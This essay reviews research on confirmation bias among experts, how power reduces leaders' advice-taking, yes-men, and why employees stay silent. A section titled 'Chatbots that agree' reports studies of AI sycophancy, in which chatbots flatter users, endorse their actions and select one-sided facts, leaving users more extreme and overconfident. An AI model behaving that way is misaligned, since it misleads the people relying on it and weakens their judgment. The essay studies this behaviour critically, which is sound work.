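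It is also unclear whether knowledge caused the bias, because people who know a lot about politics usually care a lot about it too. Taber and Lodge suggest that the less knowledgeable students seemed fairer because they lacked both the motive and the means to defend their views. If caring caused the bias, teaching an indifferent student how vetoes work would not make that student more biased. None of these students was a professional who had to act on a judgment and live with the result.

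### A skin cream and a gun ban

Numeracy is easier to study than political knowledge, because researchers can set a problem that has a right answer. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, gave 1,111 American adults a numeracy test and one of four versions of the same problem. In one version, the participants saw the results of an invented trial of a skin cream and had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or worse than people who didn't:

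| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

The cream made things worse, because about 75% of the people who used it got better (223 out of 298), compared with 84% of those who didn't (107 out of 128). It seems to work if you look only at the counts, because 223 is much more than the 75 users who got worse or the 107 non-users who got better. But more people used the cream than went without it, so the right comparison is between proportions. A second version swapped the column headings, so that the cream helped. The other two versions used the same numbers for cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns, and the columns showed whether crime had gone up or down.

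Only 41% of participants answered correctly, which is worse than guessing. More numerate people did better on the skin cream question, and three-quarters of the most numerate tenth got it right. Only 57% of that tenth got the gun ban question right. People whose political side the data supported were more likely to read it correctly than people on the other side. Kahan and colleagues estimated this gap at 25 percentage points for people who answered three numeracy questions correctly and 45 points for people who answered seven correctly. The 20-point difference between these estimates had a margin of error of 16 points, so the true difference could have been small.

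Kahan and colleagues explain the result by looking at when people bother to calculate. Numerate people, like everyone else, accept an obvious answer that suits their side, but they look harder at one that doesn't, and they have the skill to find the mistake. Kahan and colleagues add that this selective checking can be in a person's interest. A voter's opinion about gun control has almost no effect on crime, but a voter who disagrees with their own side can lose friends. This reasoning applies less well to an engineer, whose mistaken belief about a bridge can make it fall down. The researchers also say that few factual questions become tied to political loyalty. Americans don't split by party over whether antibiotics work.

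### Attempts to repeat the result

Most later studies have not found that numeracy widens the gap. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, list one independent successful replication, in Australia, six failures and three mixed results. They count a large replication by Persson and colleagues (2021), whose analysis plan was published in advance, as mixed, but other researchers have described it as a failure to replicate. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, with 1,114 participants, found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans on questions about masks, vaccines or lockdowns, and so found no gap that numeracy could widen.

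Kahan and his colleagues replied that some of the replications failed because their samples were small or unusual. Cultural Cognition's *Key Insight* (2017), a post on the website of Kahan's research project, disputes a failed replication that used only 66 students. The complaint was reasonable, and Stagnaro and colleagues designed their study to address it. They used a representative sample of 2,355 Americans, more than twice the original number, from a survey panel that one of the original researchers had accepted as suitable. Each participant saw the original numbers presented as data on one of five disputed topics.

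Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics, but numeracy helped them just as much when the answer was unwelcome as when it was welcome. On gun control, the original topic, the pattern leaned away from the original result. A welcome answer raised accuracy by 19 points among the less numerate half and by only 2 points among the more numerate half, though this difference was not statistically significant. Only taxation leaned towards the original result, and that wasn't significant either.

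This is the best single test so far, and together with the other failures it makes the original claim doubtful. Numerate people probably read political data more accurately than others, without being any less partisan about it.

### Prior belief or motive

Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2021) raised a different objection, which would apply even if every replication had succeeded. Sorting people by party also sorts them by what they already believe about the facts. A Democrat may think that gun bans reduce crime because other Democrats think so, or because of reports they have read over the years. Either way, a Democrat who sees a table that seems to show the opposite has good reason to suspect a mistake and check. People who are better at reasoning may simply rely more on what they already know, which would explain the result among numerate people without any desire to protect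 a political identity.

An example with invented numbers shows how selective checking alone can produce the original pattern. Everyone starts with the obvious wrong answer, and 70% check it if it surprises them, compared with 20% if it doesn't. Of the people who check, 80% of the numerate and 30% of the less numerate find the right answer. Numerate people are then right 56% of the time when the truth fits their beliefs and 16% of the time when it doesn't, a gap of 40 points. For less numerate people, the figures are 21% and 6%, a gap of 15 points. Both groups are equally selective about what they check, so the numerate group's gap is wider only because its members are more likely to find the right answer when they check.

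So a wider gap among skilled people doesn't prove that they are more inclined to favour their own side, or show whether the surprise came from belief or desire. To separate belief from desire, researchers have to ask people what they believe about the facts as well as which party they support, as Stagnaro and colleagues did. After they allowed for prior beliefs, a politically welcome answer still raised accuracy by 8.1 points, and an answer that matched prior beliefs raised it by a further 6. Numeracy did not significantly change either effect.

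Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, got a different result in a study of 1,000 adults. Numeracy did not widen the gap when they sorted people by political identity, but it did when they sorted them by prior opinion on gun control. That fits the objection well. However, they recruited people through an online marketplace and registered their plan only after analysing data from 429 of them. The larger representative sample deserves more weight. It suggests that belief and political loyalty both matter, though one question about prior belief can't capture everything a person knows, so some of the apparent effect of loyalty may still come from belief.

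### Forecasters and psychiatrists

These studies tested students and ordinary citizens. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts over about two decades from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. The questions included whether a country's economic growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same. On average, the forecasts were about as accurate as giving every outcome the same odds, and less accurate than simple statistical extrapolation. Specialists in a region were hardly more accurate about it than experts on other subjects.

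Tetlock also used a questionnaire to find out how the experts thought, and described them with two labels from an essay by Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" explain most events with one big idea, while "foxes" draw on many ideas and expect exceptions. Foxes made better forecasts. Hedgehogs did worst when they made long-range forecasts about their own specialty, so extra knowledge seems to have hurt them. They were also slower to change their minds when a forecast failed, and more willing to argue that they had almost been right.

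Tetlock found that knowledge was harmful mainly when combined with commitment to one big idea. This is a narrower claim than the one his results are often cited to prove, that experts are more biased than other people. Part of the hedgehogs' poor record also came from extreme forecasts, which are a sign of overconfidence. Their excuses after failed forecasts are better evidence of confirmation bias.

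*Confirmation bias* (Mendel et al., 2011) compared experts with beginners more directly. The study gave 75 psychiatrists and 75 medical students a case that looked at first like depression but was Alzheimer's disease. After making a preliminary diagnosis, participants could ask for more information. Only 13% of the psychiatrists asked mainly for information that supported their first diagnosis, compared with 25% of the students. Of the psychiatrists who searched mainly for supporting information, 70% made the wrong final diagnosis, compared with 27% of those who looked mainly for evidence against their first diagnosis.

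The psychiatrists therefore seemed less biased than the students, but the numbers are small. Thirteen per cent of 75 is ten people, and a difference this large between the two groups would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Psychiatrists also differ from students in age, knowledge and years of practice, so the study can't show which of these helped.

Intelligence seems to make little difference in either direction. *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (Stanovich, West and Toplak, 2013) reviews experiments in which people evaluated evidence or arguments on topics they had opinions about. In one, American students considered a car that was unusually deadly to people in other vehicles. About three-quarters would ban a German car of this kind from American roads, but only about half thought Germany should ban an American one. Students with higher scores on college entrance tests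 were about as biased as the rest. Stanovich and his colleagues conclude that avoiding myside bias is a separate skill that intelligence tests don't measure.

### Feeling like an expert

People who think they are experts may feel entitled to stop listening. Victor Ottati and colleagues (2015) called this "earned dogmatism". They argued that society allows experts to be more dogmatic than beginners, so people who feel expert become less open-minded. In some of their experiments, participants took either an easy or a difficult quiz about politics. Those who took the easy one did well, felt more knowledgeable, and described themselves as less open to other political views.

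Unlike in most research on experts, the experimenters decided who would feel like an expert, so differences in actual knowledge can't explain the result. But when Robert Calin-Jageman (2018) repeated some of the experiments, he found the effect with only some of the ways of making people feel expert. The experiments also mostly measured what people said about their own openness, and someone who claims to be less open may still read a contrary report carefully. The theory could be right, but these experiments only weakly support conclusions about how real experts treat evidence.

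### Where experience should help

There are good reasons to expect experience to strengthen confirmation bias in some fields and weaken it in others. It might strengthen the bias because experts know more counterarguments. A historian of central banking can think of a dozen reasons an inflation figure that contradicts their view is misleading, while a newcomer may have to accept it. Experts have also often defended their views in public, so changing their minds means admitting that they misled people. Some owe their reputation to a particular theory and could lose their standing or income if they gave it up.

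Experience should weaken the bias when experts quickly learn whether they were right. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists who had long disagreed about the value of expert intuition, agreed in 2009 that it is trustworthy only when the environment has regular patterns and the expert has had a chance to learn them. Weather forecasters meet both conditions, because they forecast similar events daily and learn the result the next day. An anaesthetist sees within minutes whether a drug has worked.

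Experts may also run better tests because they know more alternatives, like the people who had two named rules to find in the 2-4-6 puzzle. A psychiatrist who knows that a seemingly depressed patient could have Alzheimer's disease doesn't need unusual self-discipline to look for it. This may be why Mendel's psychiatrists searched better than the students.

Confirmation bias should therefore grow with experience mostly in fields where results come late or are open to interpretation, and where people become known for their opinions. Examples are political commentary, corporate strategy and disputes between academic schools. The bias should shrink with experience in weather forecasting and in much of anaesthesia and engineering. Forensic examiners have trouble learning from experience because they rarely find out whether a match was correct, and a conviction is weak evidence that it was if the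 conviction depended on their own testimony. The fingerprint examiners in the Madrid experiment had long experience but probably very little useful feedback.

Many jobs give quick feedback on some things and little on others. A surgeon learns immediately about bleeding, but may never hear whether an operation was worthwhile ten years later. Finance executives see stock prices constantly, but that doesn't seem to make them good at judging their own predictions. Berthet describes surveys from 2001 to 2011 in which senior finance executives gave a range they were 80% sure would contain the stock market's return over the next year. The actual return was within the range only 36% of the time. This is overconfidence rather than confirmation bias, but it shows that having a lot of information isn't the same as getting useful feedback. An annual forecast produces only one result a year, and executives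 can always blame a miss on some unexpected event.

### The bias blind spot

Experts might be able to correct for their bias if they noticed it, but people see bias in others' judgment more readily than in their own. Psychologists call this the bias blind spot. In a sample of more than 600 Americans, over 85% thought they were less biased than the average American, and only one person claimed to be more biased.

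Emily Pronin and Matthew Kugler (2007) traced the bias blind spot to the evidence people use. We judge other people's bias by their actions, but we look for our own in our thoughts and usually find none. Pronin and Kugler recorded people thinking aloud about whether bias had affected one of their answers. The speakers generally convinced themselves that it hadn't, but the recordings did not convince other people who heard them.

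Intelligence doesn't protect against the bias blind spot. In *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot*, West, Russell Meserve and Stanovich (2012) found that students who did better on tests of thinking ability had blind spots at least as large as other students'. Students who claimed to be less biased than others were no better at avoiding the biases. Their claims may have seemed reasonable to them, since able students are better than average at many things.

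Jeff Kukucka and colleagues (2017) surveyed 403 forensic examiners in 21 countries and found a similar pattern among professionals. About 71% agreed that cognitive bias was a concern in forensic science as a whole, 52% said the same of their own specialty, and only 26% thought that bias affected their own judgments. These answers could all be true, because a field can have a serious problem even if most of its members do good work. But the blind spot would produce this kind of steady decline as the questions moved from the whole field to the examiners' own judgments.

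An expert's sincere denial of bias is therefore poor evidence that the expert is unbiased. If biased and unbiased experts would both deny bias 95% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the denial should not change anyone's mind. The blind spot can also make arguments worse, because someone who has looked inward and found no bias may conclude that those who disagree must be biased.

### Correcting one's own reasoning

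If people can't see their own bias, telling them to be fair is unlikely to help much. Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston (1984) tested this in *Considering the Opposite* by repeating the death-penalty experiment with new instructions. They told some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible, and others to ask at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. The students told to be unbiased were as biased as those in the original experiment, but considering the opposite result largely removed the bias.

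The second instruction probably worked better because it gave the students something specific to do. Suppose a manager reads that sales rose in a trial at 40 shops and decides that 40 shops are enough. The manager can then imagine that sales had fallen in the same trial. If 40 shops would now seem too few, the manager was letting the result decide whether the trial was large enough.

Considering the opposite doesn't always work. A similar instruction failed to remove allegiance in the forensic experiments by Sauerland and colleagues. Perhaps a general reminder is too vague, or perhaps the technique is weaker against loyalty to a client than against prior belief. People can also overdo it. When Tetlock asked experts to imagine many ways events could turn out, they found so many plausible that their probabilities added up to more than 100%. Foxes were especially prone to this. Checking one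 specific judgment against one opposite result avoids most of that problem.

Sometimes it is easier to change how the evidence looks. Yu and Opfer replaced the table of numbers in the gun-ban problem with two lines of equal length, one for each group of cities, and coloured part of each line to show the share where crime had risen. Participants could compare the proportions without arithmetic. Accuracy was 75% higher with the lines than with the table. The improvement was similar for political and neutral topics, and for welcome and unwelcome results, so the lines seem to have prevented mistakes generally rather than partisan mistakes specifically.

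Drawing a diagram may help with decisions too. In an experiment that Berthet describes, management students chose between two business strategies. When the description emphasised possible gains, 45.5% chose the safer option, compared with 9% when it emphasised possible losses. This framing effect, which is a different bias from confirmation bias, disappeared when students first drew a map of the causes and consequences they were considering. Senior managers at a bank showed the same bias despite their experience, and drawing a map also helped them.

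Training aims for a more lasting improvement. Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Carey Morewedge studied 290 graduate students in three professional programmes for *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (2019). The students played a video game that taught them about confirmation bias and gave them feedback on their mistakes. The training schedule determined whether they played it before or after working on a business case in one of their courses. Nobody told them the case was related to the game.

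The case was based on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after seals failed in cold weather. In the business version, a racing team has to decide whether to race despite a series of engine failures. Looking only at the failures makes temperature seem unimportant. To see the danger of racing in the cold, students also had to consider the races in which the engine had not failed. Students who had already done the training were less likely to choose to race, the inferior solution. The paper originally reported a 29% reduction, which a published correction lowered to 19%.

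Even the lower figure would be a good result for one training session, especially since nothing reminded the students to use what they had learned. However, the course schedule determined who trained first, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Everyone also worked on a single case with a known trap. The students had no money or reputation at stake in the race, so training may do less for an executive who has already announced a launch date.

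## How power narrows the advice a leader hears

Colleagues may notice a bias that a leader can't see, so advice is one of the main safeguards against a leader's mistaken beliefs. Power can weaken this safeguard. Leaders who feel powerful tend to be surer of their first judgment and to give other people's views less weight. They also influence who advises them and who gets promoted, so over time they may end up surrounded by people who agree with them.

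### Weight on advice

Psychologists usually study advice with an estimation task. A participant estimates some quantity, sees another person's estimate and then gives a final answer. The weight on advice is how far the participant moved, as a share of the distance to the adviser's estimate:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a manager expects a project to take 10 months, an engineer says 16, and the manager settles on 12. The weight on advice is (12 − 10)/(16 − 10), or one third. A weight of 0 would mean the manager ignored the engineer, 0.5 that the manager averaged the two estimates, and 1 that the manager adopted the engineer's estimate.

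Averaging is a good rule when neither person knows more than the other. If the project takes 14 months, the manager's first estimate was off by four months and the engineer's by two, but their average, 13, is off by only one. The errors partly cancel because one person guessed too low and the other too high. If both guess too low, the average is still closer than the worse estimate. Yet most people give advice much less than half the weight.

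Someone who knows more than the adviser should give the advice less weight. If the two people's errors are independent and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the best weight for the advice is a²/(a² + b²), where a is the typical size of the decision maker's error and b is the typical size of the adviser's. That weight is 0.5 when their errors are typically the same size, and still 0.2 when the adviser's are twice as large.

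### Power and confidence

See, Morrison and colleagues (2011), in *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*, tested whether power reduces the weight people give to advice. In one experiment, 254 adults estimated the value of the coins in three jars. Each then spent two minutes writing about a time they had power, a time they lacked it, or their recent meals. They rated their confidence, then saw what were presented as another person's estimates but were the correct answers to the nearest dollar.

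People who had written about having power gave this advice a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.28 for those who had written about lacking it and 0.26 for those who had written about meals. They were also more confident, although their first estimates were no more accurate. The meals group behaved much like the powerless group, so the difference probably arose because feeling powerful made people less open to advice, not because feeling powerless made them more open.

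Taking perfect advice was bound to help, so the next experiment used real guesses as advice. In it, 126 students estimated tuition fees at seven universities and saw earlier students' answers, which varied in quality. Participants who felt powerful gave the advice a weight of 0.19, while those who felt powerless gave it 0.25. By the formula above, 0.19 would be the best weight only if the adviser's typical error were about twice the participant's own, and there was no reason to expect such a gap between students at the same university.

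The powerful group's final estimates were off by $10,015 on average and the powerless group's by $8,748. According to the paper's abstract, participants with more power were less accurate, but a difference this large would occur by chance about 9% of the time. Clearer evidence is that the powerful group did $1,542 worse than it would have by averaging every answer with the adviser's, while the powerless group did only $498 worse.

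Writing about a memory for a few minutes is a poor substitute for running a company, so See and colleagues also surveyed 208 people who were about to start a business degree, most of whom still had full-time jobs. Participants rated their own confidence and their power over pay, hiring and decisions. About four coworkers per participant then rated how open that person was to other people's input.

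The correlation between power and openness was only −0.09, too weak to distinguish from zero. It became statistically significant, though still weak, once the researchers allowed for gender, how long the coworkers had known the participant, and whether they considered the participant a good leader. The last adjustment is reasonable, because people who admire a colleague may rate them highly on everything. But the researchers left out ratings from the participants' subordinates, who would have known most about how their bosses used power. The survey also can't show that power came first, since confident people may be more likely to win promotion.

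### Do powerful people listen to experts?

It would matter less if powerful people ignored poor advice but still listened to experts. Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012), in *Power, competitiveness, and advice taking*, used similar writing exercises and paid participants for accurate estimates. In one experiment, some advisers had practised the task ten times with feedback. In another, the adviser had scored either in the top 5% or about average. The table gives the share of judgments in which participants ignored the advice completely:

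| Adviser | Participants who felt powerful | Participants who felt powerless |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 67.7% | 23.3% |
| Experienced | 75.5% | 9.4% |
| Average scorer | 53.3% | 31.0% |
| Top 5% | 56.0% | 6.7% |

Participants who felt powerless ignored good advisers much less often than ordinary ones, while those who felt powerful ignored both about as often. Tost and colleagues suggest that powerful people see an expert as a rival. When the adviser was a top scorer, participants who felt powerful rated their competitiveness at 5.7 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.3 for those who felt powerless. In another experiment, all 202 participants wrote about having power, and the researchers told them they would later either compete or cooperate with the adviser. Those who expected to compete ignored the top scorers 38.7% of the time, compared with 15.1% for those who expected to cooperate.

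These results need independent replication before anyone relies on them. Joe Simmons and his colleagues at the research blog Data Colada gave Harvard evidence of fraud in four studies that Francesca Gino had co-authored. Harvard investigated and placed her on leave, and she sued the bloggers for defamation. That dispute was about other papers and does not show that anything is wrong with the advice experiments. However, Many Co-Authors, a website where her co-authors reported where their data came from, lists Gino as involved in collecting the data for all four advice experiments. The site does not check these reports.

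The size of the effect is another reason for caution. In the experiment with experienced and inexperienced advisers, participants estimated the value of coins in jars, as in one of See's experiments. The powerful and powerless groups differed by 0.49 in the weight they gave advice, more than five times the 0.09 difference that See and colleagues found. The populations and payments differed, but the smaller figure is the safer guide. The claim that power makes people ignore experts in particular depends on this one set of experiments.

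The same caution applies to *When Power Makes Others Speechless* (2013), by the same three researchers. They found that leaders who felt powerful talked more, and that their teams communicated less and therefore performed worse. This happened only when the leader held a formal position, because the other members then deferred to the leader. A leader like this would hear less advice, even before discounting any of it.

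### Whose advice chief executives seek

Chief executives usually choose their own advisers, whereas the researchers chose them in these experiments. In *Getting by with the Advice of Their Friends*, McDonald and Westphal (2003) studied how chief executives make that choice because they wanted to explain why companies that are doing badly often keep the strategy that got them there. They surveyed chief executives to find out which executives at other companies they went to for advice, and used company records to measure performance and changes in strategy.

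When their companies performed poorly, chief executives sought more advice from friends, people in the same industry and people with the same professional background, such as finance or marketing. They sought less from acquaintances and people unlike themselves. Executives who sought advice this way changed strategy less, and further results suggested that their choice of advisers hurt later performance. McDonald and Westphal argue that bad results make executives unsure of their beliefs, and that unsure people turn to those likely to share their assumptions. An executive could choose such advisers while sincerely looking for help.

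The researchers couldn't randomly assign companies to do badly, so other explanations remain possible. An executive in trouble may talk to friends because an acquaintance might leak the news. In a declining industry, outsiders may know too little to help. Some companies may have been right to keep their strategy, although the later results count against this as a general explanation. The study provides good evidence that struggling executives consult a narrower circle, but weaker evidence that they do so for reassurance or that the narrower circle kept them from changing strategy.

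Something similar seems to happen inside companies. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Confirming behaviour* (2020) describes a study in which chief executives of poorly performing firms consulted internal advisers who were less likely to offer fresh insight. Corporate governance may be able to counter this tendency. *Getting Them To Think Outside The Circle* (McDonald, Khanna and Westphal, 2008) links governance to whom chief executives ask for advice outside the firm, and links those choices to better performance.

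Boards are supposed to provide independent judgment, but powerful chief executives can influence who joins them. Fracassi and Tate (2012), in *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance*, found that firms with more powerful chief executives were more likely to appoint directors who already had ties to the chief executive. Hadlock, Huang and colleagues, in *Protecting Your Friends*, found that division managers with a connection to the chief executive were much more likely to be promoted and much less likely to leave. Their departures were unrelated to their units' performance, and they were relatively poor at rescuing units in serious trouble. These studies measured connections rather than agreement, and a connected manager may be the one person who can safely be blunt. But if a chief executive's contacts mostly share the same background, favouring them will also reduce the range of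 opinion.

### Flattery and yes-men

*Set up for a Fall* (Park, Westphal and Stern, 2011) reviews earlier research that found fairly consistently that flattery and opinion conformity (agreeing with someone to please them) make the person using them better liked. Field studies have also linked these tactics to better performance reviews, higher pay and faster promotion.

Park and colleagues then studied how flattery affects the person who receives it. They used surveys to measure how much flattery and agreement chief executives received and how highly the executives rated their own strategic judgment, and they took data on strategy and performance from company records. Executives who received more flattery and agreement rated their judgment more highly and were less likely to change strategy after poor results.

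The order of events fits the theory that flattery makes chief executives overconfident, and that overconfidence then makes them resist change. But nobody assigned the flattery at random. A chief executive who is already self-assured and dislikes criticism may both attract flatterers and resist change, and no set of statistical controls can fully rule this out.

Even leaders who aren't vain can end up with advisers who agree with them. Canice Prendergast's *A Theory of Yes Men* (1993) considers a manager who judges an employee's work by comparing it with the manager's own findings. The employee then does best by shifting the report toward what the manager seems to think. Suppose the manager expects a market to grow by 10% and an analyst's data point to 4%. An analyst who knows the manager's figure may report 8%, because reporting 4% would look incompetent. The manager wanted an honest estimate,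 but now treats the 8% as independent support, even though the analyst based it partly on the manager's own figure.

### Overconfident chief executives

Other research examines overconfidence in chief executives, but not whom they listen to. Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate measured overconfidence using stock options, which let an executive buy company shares at a fixed price. Much of an executive's wealth and future income already depends on the company, so a cautious one should usually cash in the options once the share price has risen far enough. Malmendier and Tate classified executives who kept their options past that point as overconfident. Inside information doesn't seem to explain the choice, since on average these executives gained nothing by waiting.

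*Who Makes Acquisitions?* (2008) found that the odds of making an acquisition were 65% higher for overconfident chief executives. When they announced a deal, the buyer's share price fell by an average of 0.9%, compared with 0.12% when other chief executives did.

This research compares chief executives with one another, and all of them have a great deal of power, so it can't show that power caused the overconfidence. It also doesn't measure advice. An executive could consult widely, weigh every opinion fairly and still think too highly of the company, or could ignore advice about a factory and be realistic about the share price. Both lines of research find harm from excessive confidence, but a remedy for poor advice-taking might not prevent bad acquisitions.

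### When a leader is right to discount advice

Leaders sometimes have good reasons to give advice little weight. They may have to act before anyone can check the facts, they may know things they can't share, and their advisers may want something for themselves.

Speed is a good reason to decide without consultation when delay would do more harm than a mistake. A ship's captain who sees an obstacle ahead should turn without holding a meeting. Business decisions are seldom that urgent, and consultation may not slow them down much. In *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (1989), Kathleen Eisenhardt studied eight microcomputer companies and found that the executives who decided fastest used more information and considered more alternatives than the slow ones. They took advice from the whole team but relied most on one or two experienced colleagues. Eight companies in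 one industry can't settle the matter, but they show that executives can take advice and still decide quickly.

Patrick Bolton, Markus Brunnermeier and Laura Veldkamp (2013) argue in *Leadership, Coordination, and Corporate Culture* that a leader may also need to be hard to persuade so that other people can plan. Staff will hesitate to build their work around a strategy if they think the leader will abandon it at the next piece of news. A leader who trusts their first judgment too much can therefore be better for the organisation than one who weighs everything correctly. In their model, this advantage shrinks when staff have important information of their own, because a stubborn leader won't learn from it.

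Leaders with private information are justified in giving advice less weight, in line with the formula above. A chief executive who is secretly negotiating a merger can reasonably overrule a planner who doesn't know about it. But the secret justifies this only on matters the merger affects, not on how long a factory takes to build. In the experiments, people who felt powerful had no private information, and their first estimates were no better than anyone else's.

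Advice is harder to interpret when the adviser has an interest in the outcome. Suppose a division head would recommend expanding the division 95% of the time if expansion were a good idea and 60% of the time if it were a bad one, and the leader starts at even odds. A recommendation to expand has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, so the leader should be only 61% sure that expansion is a good idea. If the division head advises against expansion, the ratio is 0.40/0.05, or 8 to 1 against, and the leader should be 89% sure that it is a bad idea. A leader who has learned to ignore the division head altogether will miss these rare warnings, which are much stronger evidence than the recommendations to expand.

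A leader can be right to discount a piece of advice for a specific reason. The strongest evidence against a leader's judgment is that they discount all advice by the same amount, whether it comes from an expert or a novice, and whether it is a warning or a sales pitch.

### Chatbots that agree

An executive can now ask an AI chatbot, which has no career to protect, for a second opinion. But chatbots often tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. The business professor Amar Bhidé told IMD (2025), a Swiss business school, that they "play courtier, not devil's advocate", and predicted that a chief executive who asked one about strategy would probably hear that the current strategy was sound. This was an untested opinion, but experiments on people other than chief executives support part of it.

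Myra Cheng and colleagues found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human respondents did. In experiments with about 1,600 people, participants who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again. An AI company that trains its models on users' ratings may therefore make the same mistake as a chief executive who promotes the most agreeable managers. OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT in April 2025 because it was too flattering, and said a new training signal from users' ratings had probably contributed.

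Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) studied political opinions in *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*. Across three experiments with 3,285 people, short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made participants' views more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that disagreed had the opposite effect. Participants thought the agreeable chatbot was unbiased and the disagreeing one highly biased. When the researchers separated praise from the choice of facts, they found that praise made the conversations more enjoyable, but one-sided facts made people more certain. Telling a chatbot to stop complimenting users may therefore do little if it still picks facts to suit them.

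*Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (José Parra-Moyano, Patrick Reinmoeller and Karl Schmedders, *Harvard Business Review*, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on executives. More than 300 managers and executives looked at a chart of Nvidia's recent share price and forecast the price a month later. Some discussed the forecast with colleagues, while others consulted ChatGPT. Everyone could then revise their forecast. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and more confident, and their forecasts were worse than those of the people who had talked to colleagues.

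This experiment didn't isolate the effect of flattery. ChatGPT may have encouraged optimism by extending the rising trend on the chart, or by giving long and authoritative answers. The comparison group had a discussion, so the result doesn't show that ChatGPT users did worse than they would have done alone. Everyone also forecast the same share, and the optimists would have looked right if its price had soared that month. Companies have since replaced the models in all of these studies, so the effects may now be larger or smaller.

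Some of the risk comes from how people phrase their questions. An executive who writes "I'm planning to buy this company; what do you think?" has told the chatbot which answer would please them. It is probably better to describe the purchase without saying who favours it, or to ask for the best case for and against in separate conversations. This is the same precaution as blinding in a forensic laboratory.

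### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

Leaders can take similar precautions with human advisers. See and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that power may do less harm when people hear advice before forming their own estimate. A leader who asks for the engineer's figure first has no earlier number to defend. The leader must also keep any preference private, or the engineer may do what the analyst did in the yes-man example.

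Another common precaution is to appoint a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the plan. Charles Schwenk (1990) combined the results of experiments on this method in *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*. People given a plan and a devil's advocate's critique of it made better decisions than those given only an expert's recommendation. Dialectical inquiry, in which someone also presents a rival plan based on opposite assumptions, had no clear advantage over the expert's recommendation. The critique may work better because it exposes weak assumptions without asking people to accept other doubtful ones. Most of these experiments gave a written case to people who had no stake in the plan. A chief executive who proposed the plan might be less receptive.

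*Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, 2001) compared groups that contained a real dissenter with groups in which a devil's advocate argued the same position because the experimenters had told them to. The real dissenter led the others to think of more and better solutions than any of three versions of the devil's advocate did. In related work, a devil's advocate mostly prompted people to think of further arguments for their original view.

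These findings are compatible, because Schwenk compared a devil's advocate with no critic and Nemeth compared one with a real dissenter. Nemeth also measured the ideas people produced, and more ideas don't always lead to a better decision. Still, role-playing might be less effective because everyone knows the devil's advocate will stop objecting when the meeting ends, so nobody has to change the plan to satisfy them. A group may even become more confident because it believes it has heard the other side.

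A leader who knows of someone with real doubts should ask that person to make the case, and give them time and access to the data. The leader doesn't have to accept the dissenter's conclusion, which may be wrong. An assigned critic is a reasonable substitute when nobody disagrees, but it is hard for a leader to know whether anyone does, because the people with the most serious doubts may be the least willing to speak up.

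## Why people who disagree stay silent

An employee who disagrees with a leader takes a personal risk by saying so, while most of the benefit goes to other people. In UT Austin's *Companies that quiet employee opinions alienate workers* (2009), Mary Gray, a human resources executive at a credit union in Texas, describes an employee who came to her with a complaint on the employee's last day of work, the only time she felt safe doing so. The complaint would have been at least as useful to the credit union a year earlier, but by the last day there was little anyone could do to punish her for it.

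### Weighing the risk

We can write the employee's decision as a comparison. Speaking is worthwhile for the employee if

p × V > q × C

where p is the chance that speaking changes the outcome, V is what the change is worth to the employee, q is the chance of a penalty, and C is what the penalty would cost.

In this invented example, an engineer thinks a product will fail if the company launches it in June, at a cost to the company of $10 million. She thinks an objection has a 10% chance of delaying the launch. A delay would be worth $20,000 to her, because she would keep her bonus and avoid months of repair work. She also sees a 3% chance that objecting will lose her a promotion worth $50,000. Her expected gain of $2,000 exceeds her expected loss of $1,500, so she objects.

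Now suppose that the chief executive opens the meeting by calling the June launch the right decision:

| | Before the chief executive speaks | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of changing the outcome (p) | 10% | 4% |
| Value of the change to the engineer (V) | $20,000 | $16,000 |
| Chance of a penalty (q) | 3% | 8% |
| Cost of the penalty (C) | $50,000 | $60,000 |
| Expected gain | $2,000 | $640 |
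| Expected penalty | $1,500 | $4,800 |

The chance of success falls because the chief executive would now have to back down in public. The value of a delay falls because the engineer wonders whether the chief executive knows something she doesn't. A penalty becomes more likely because objecting now means contradicting the chief executive, when a minute earlier it would only have provided information. The penalty could also be more severe because an embarrassed superior may hold a grudge for longer. *When Employees Speak Up, Companies Win*, in *MIT Sloan Management Review*, similarly says that leaders can feel especially threatened by proposals to change something they helped create.

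The engineer now keeps quiet, and either change in probability alone would have been enough to silence her. Her silence is reasonable for her, even though her objection would still be worth $400,000 to the company on average.

Few people do this arithmetic, and frightened people may overestimate the danger because they more easily remember cases that ended badly.

### What people keep from their bosses

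Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 part-time business students who worked full-time. Thirty-four (85%) had at least once felt unable to raise with a superior an issue they thought was important. About half generally felt comfortable raising problems at work, and nearly a quarter did not feel comfortable at all.

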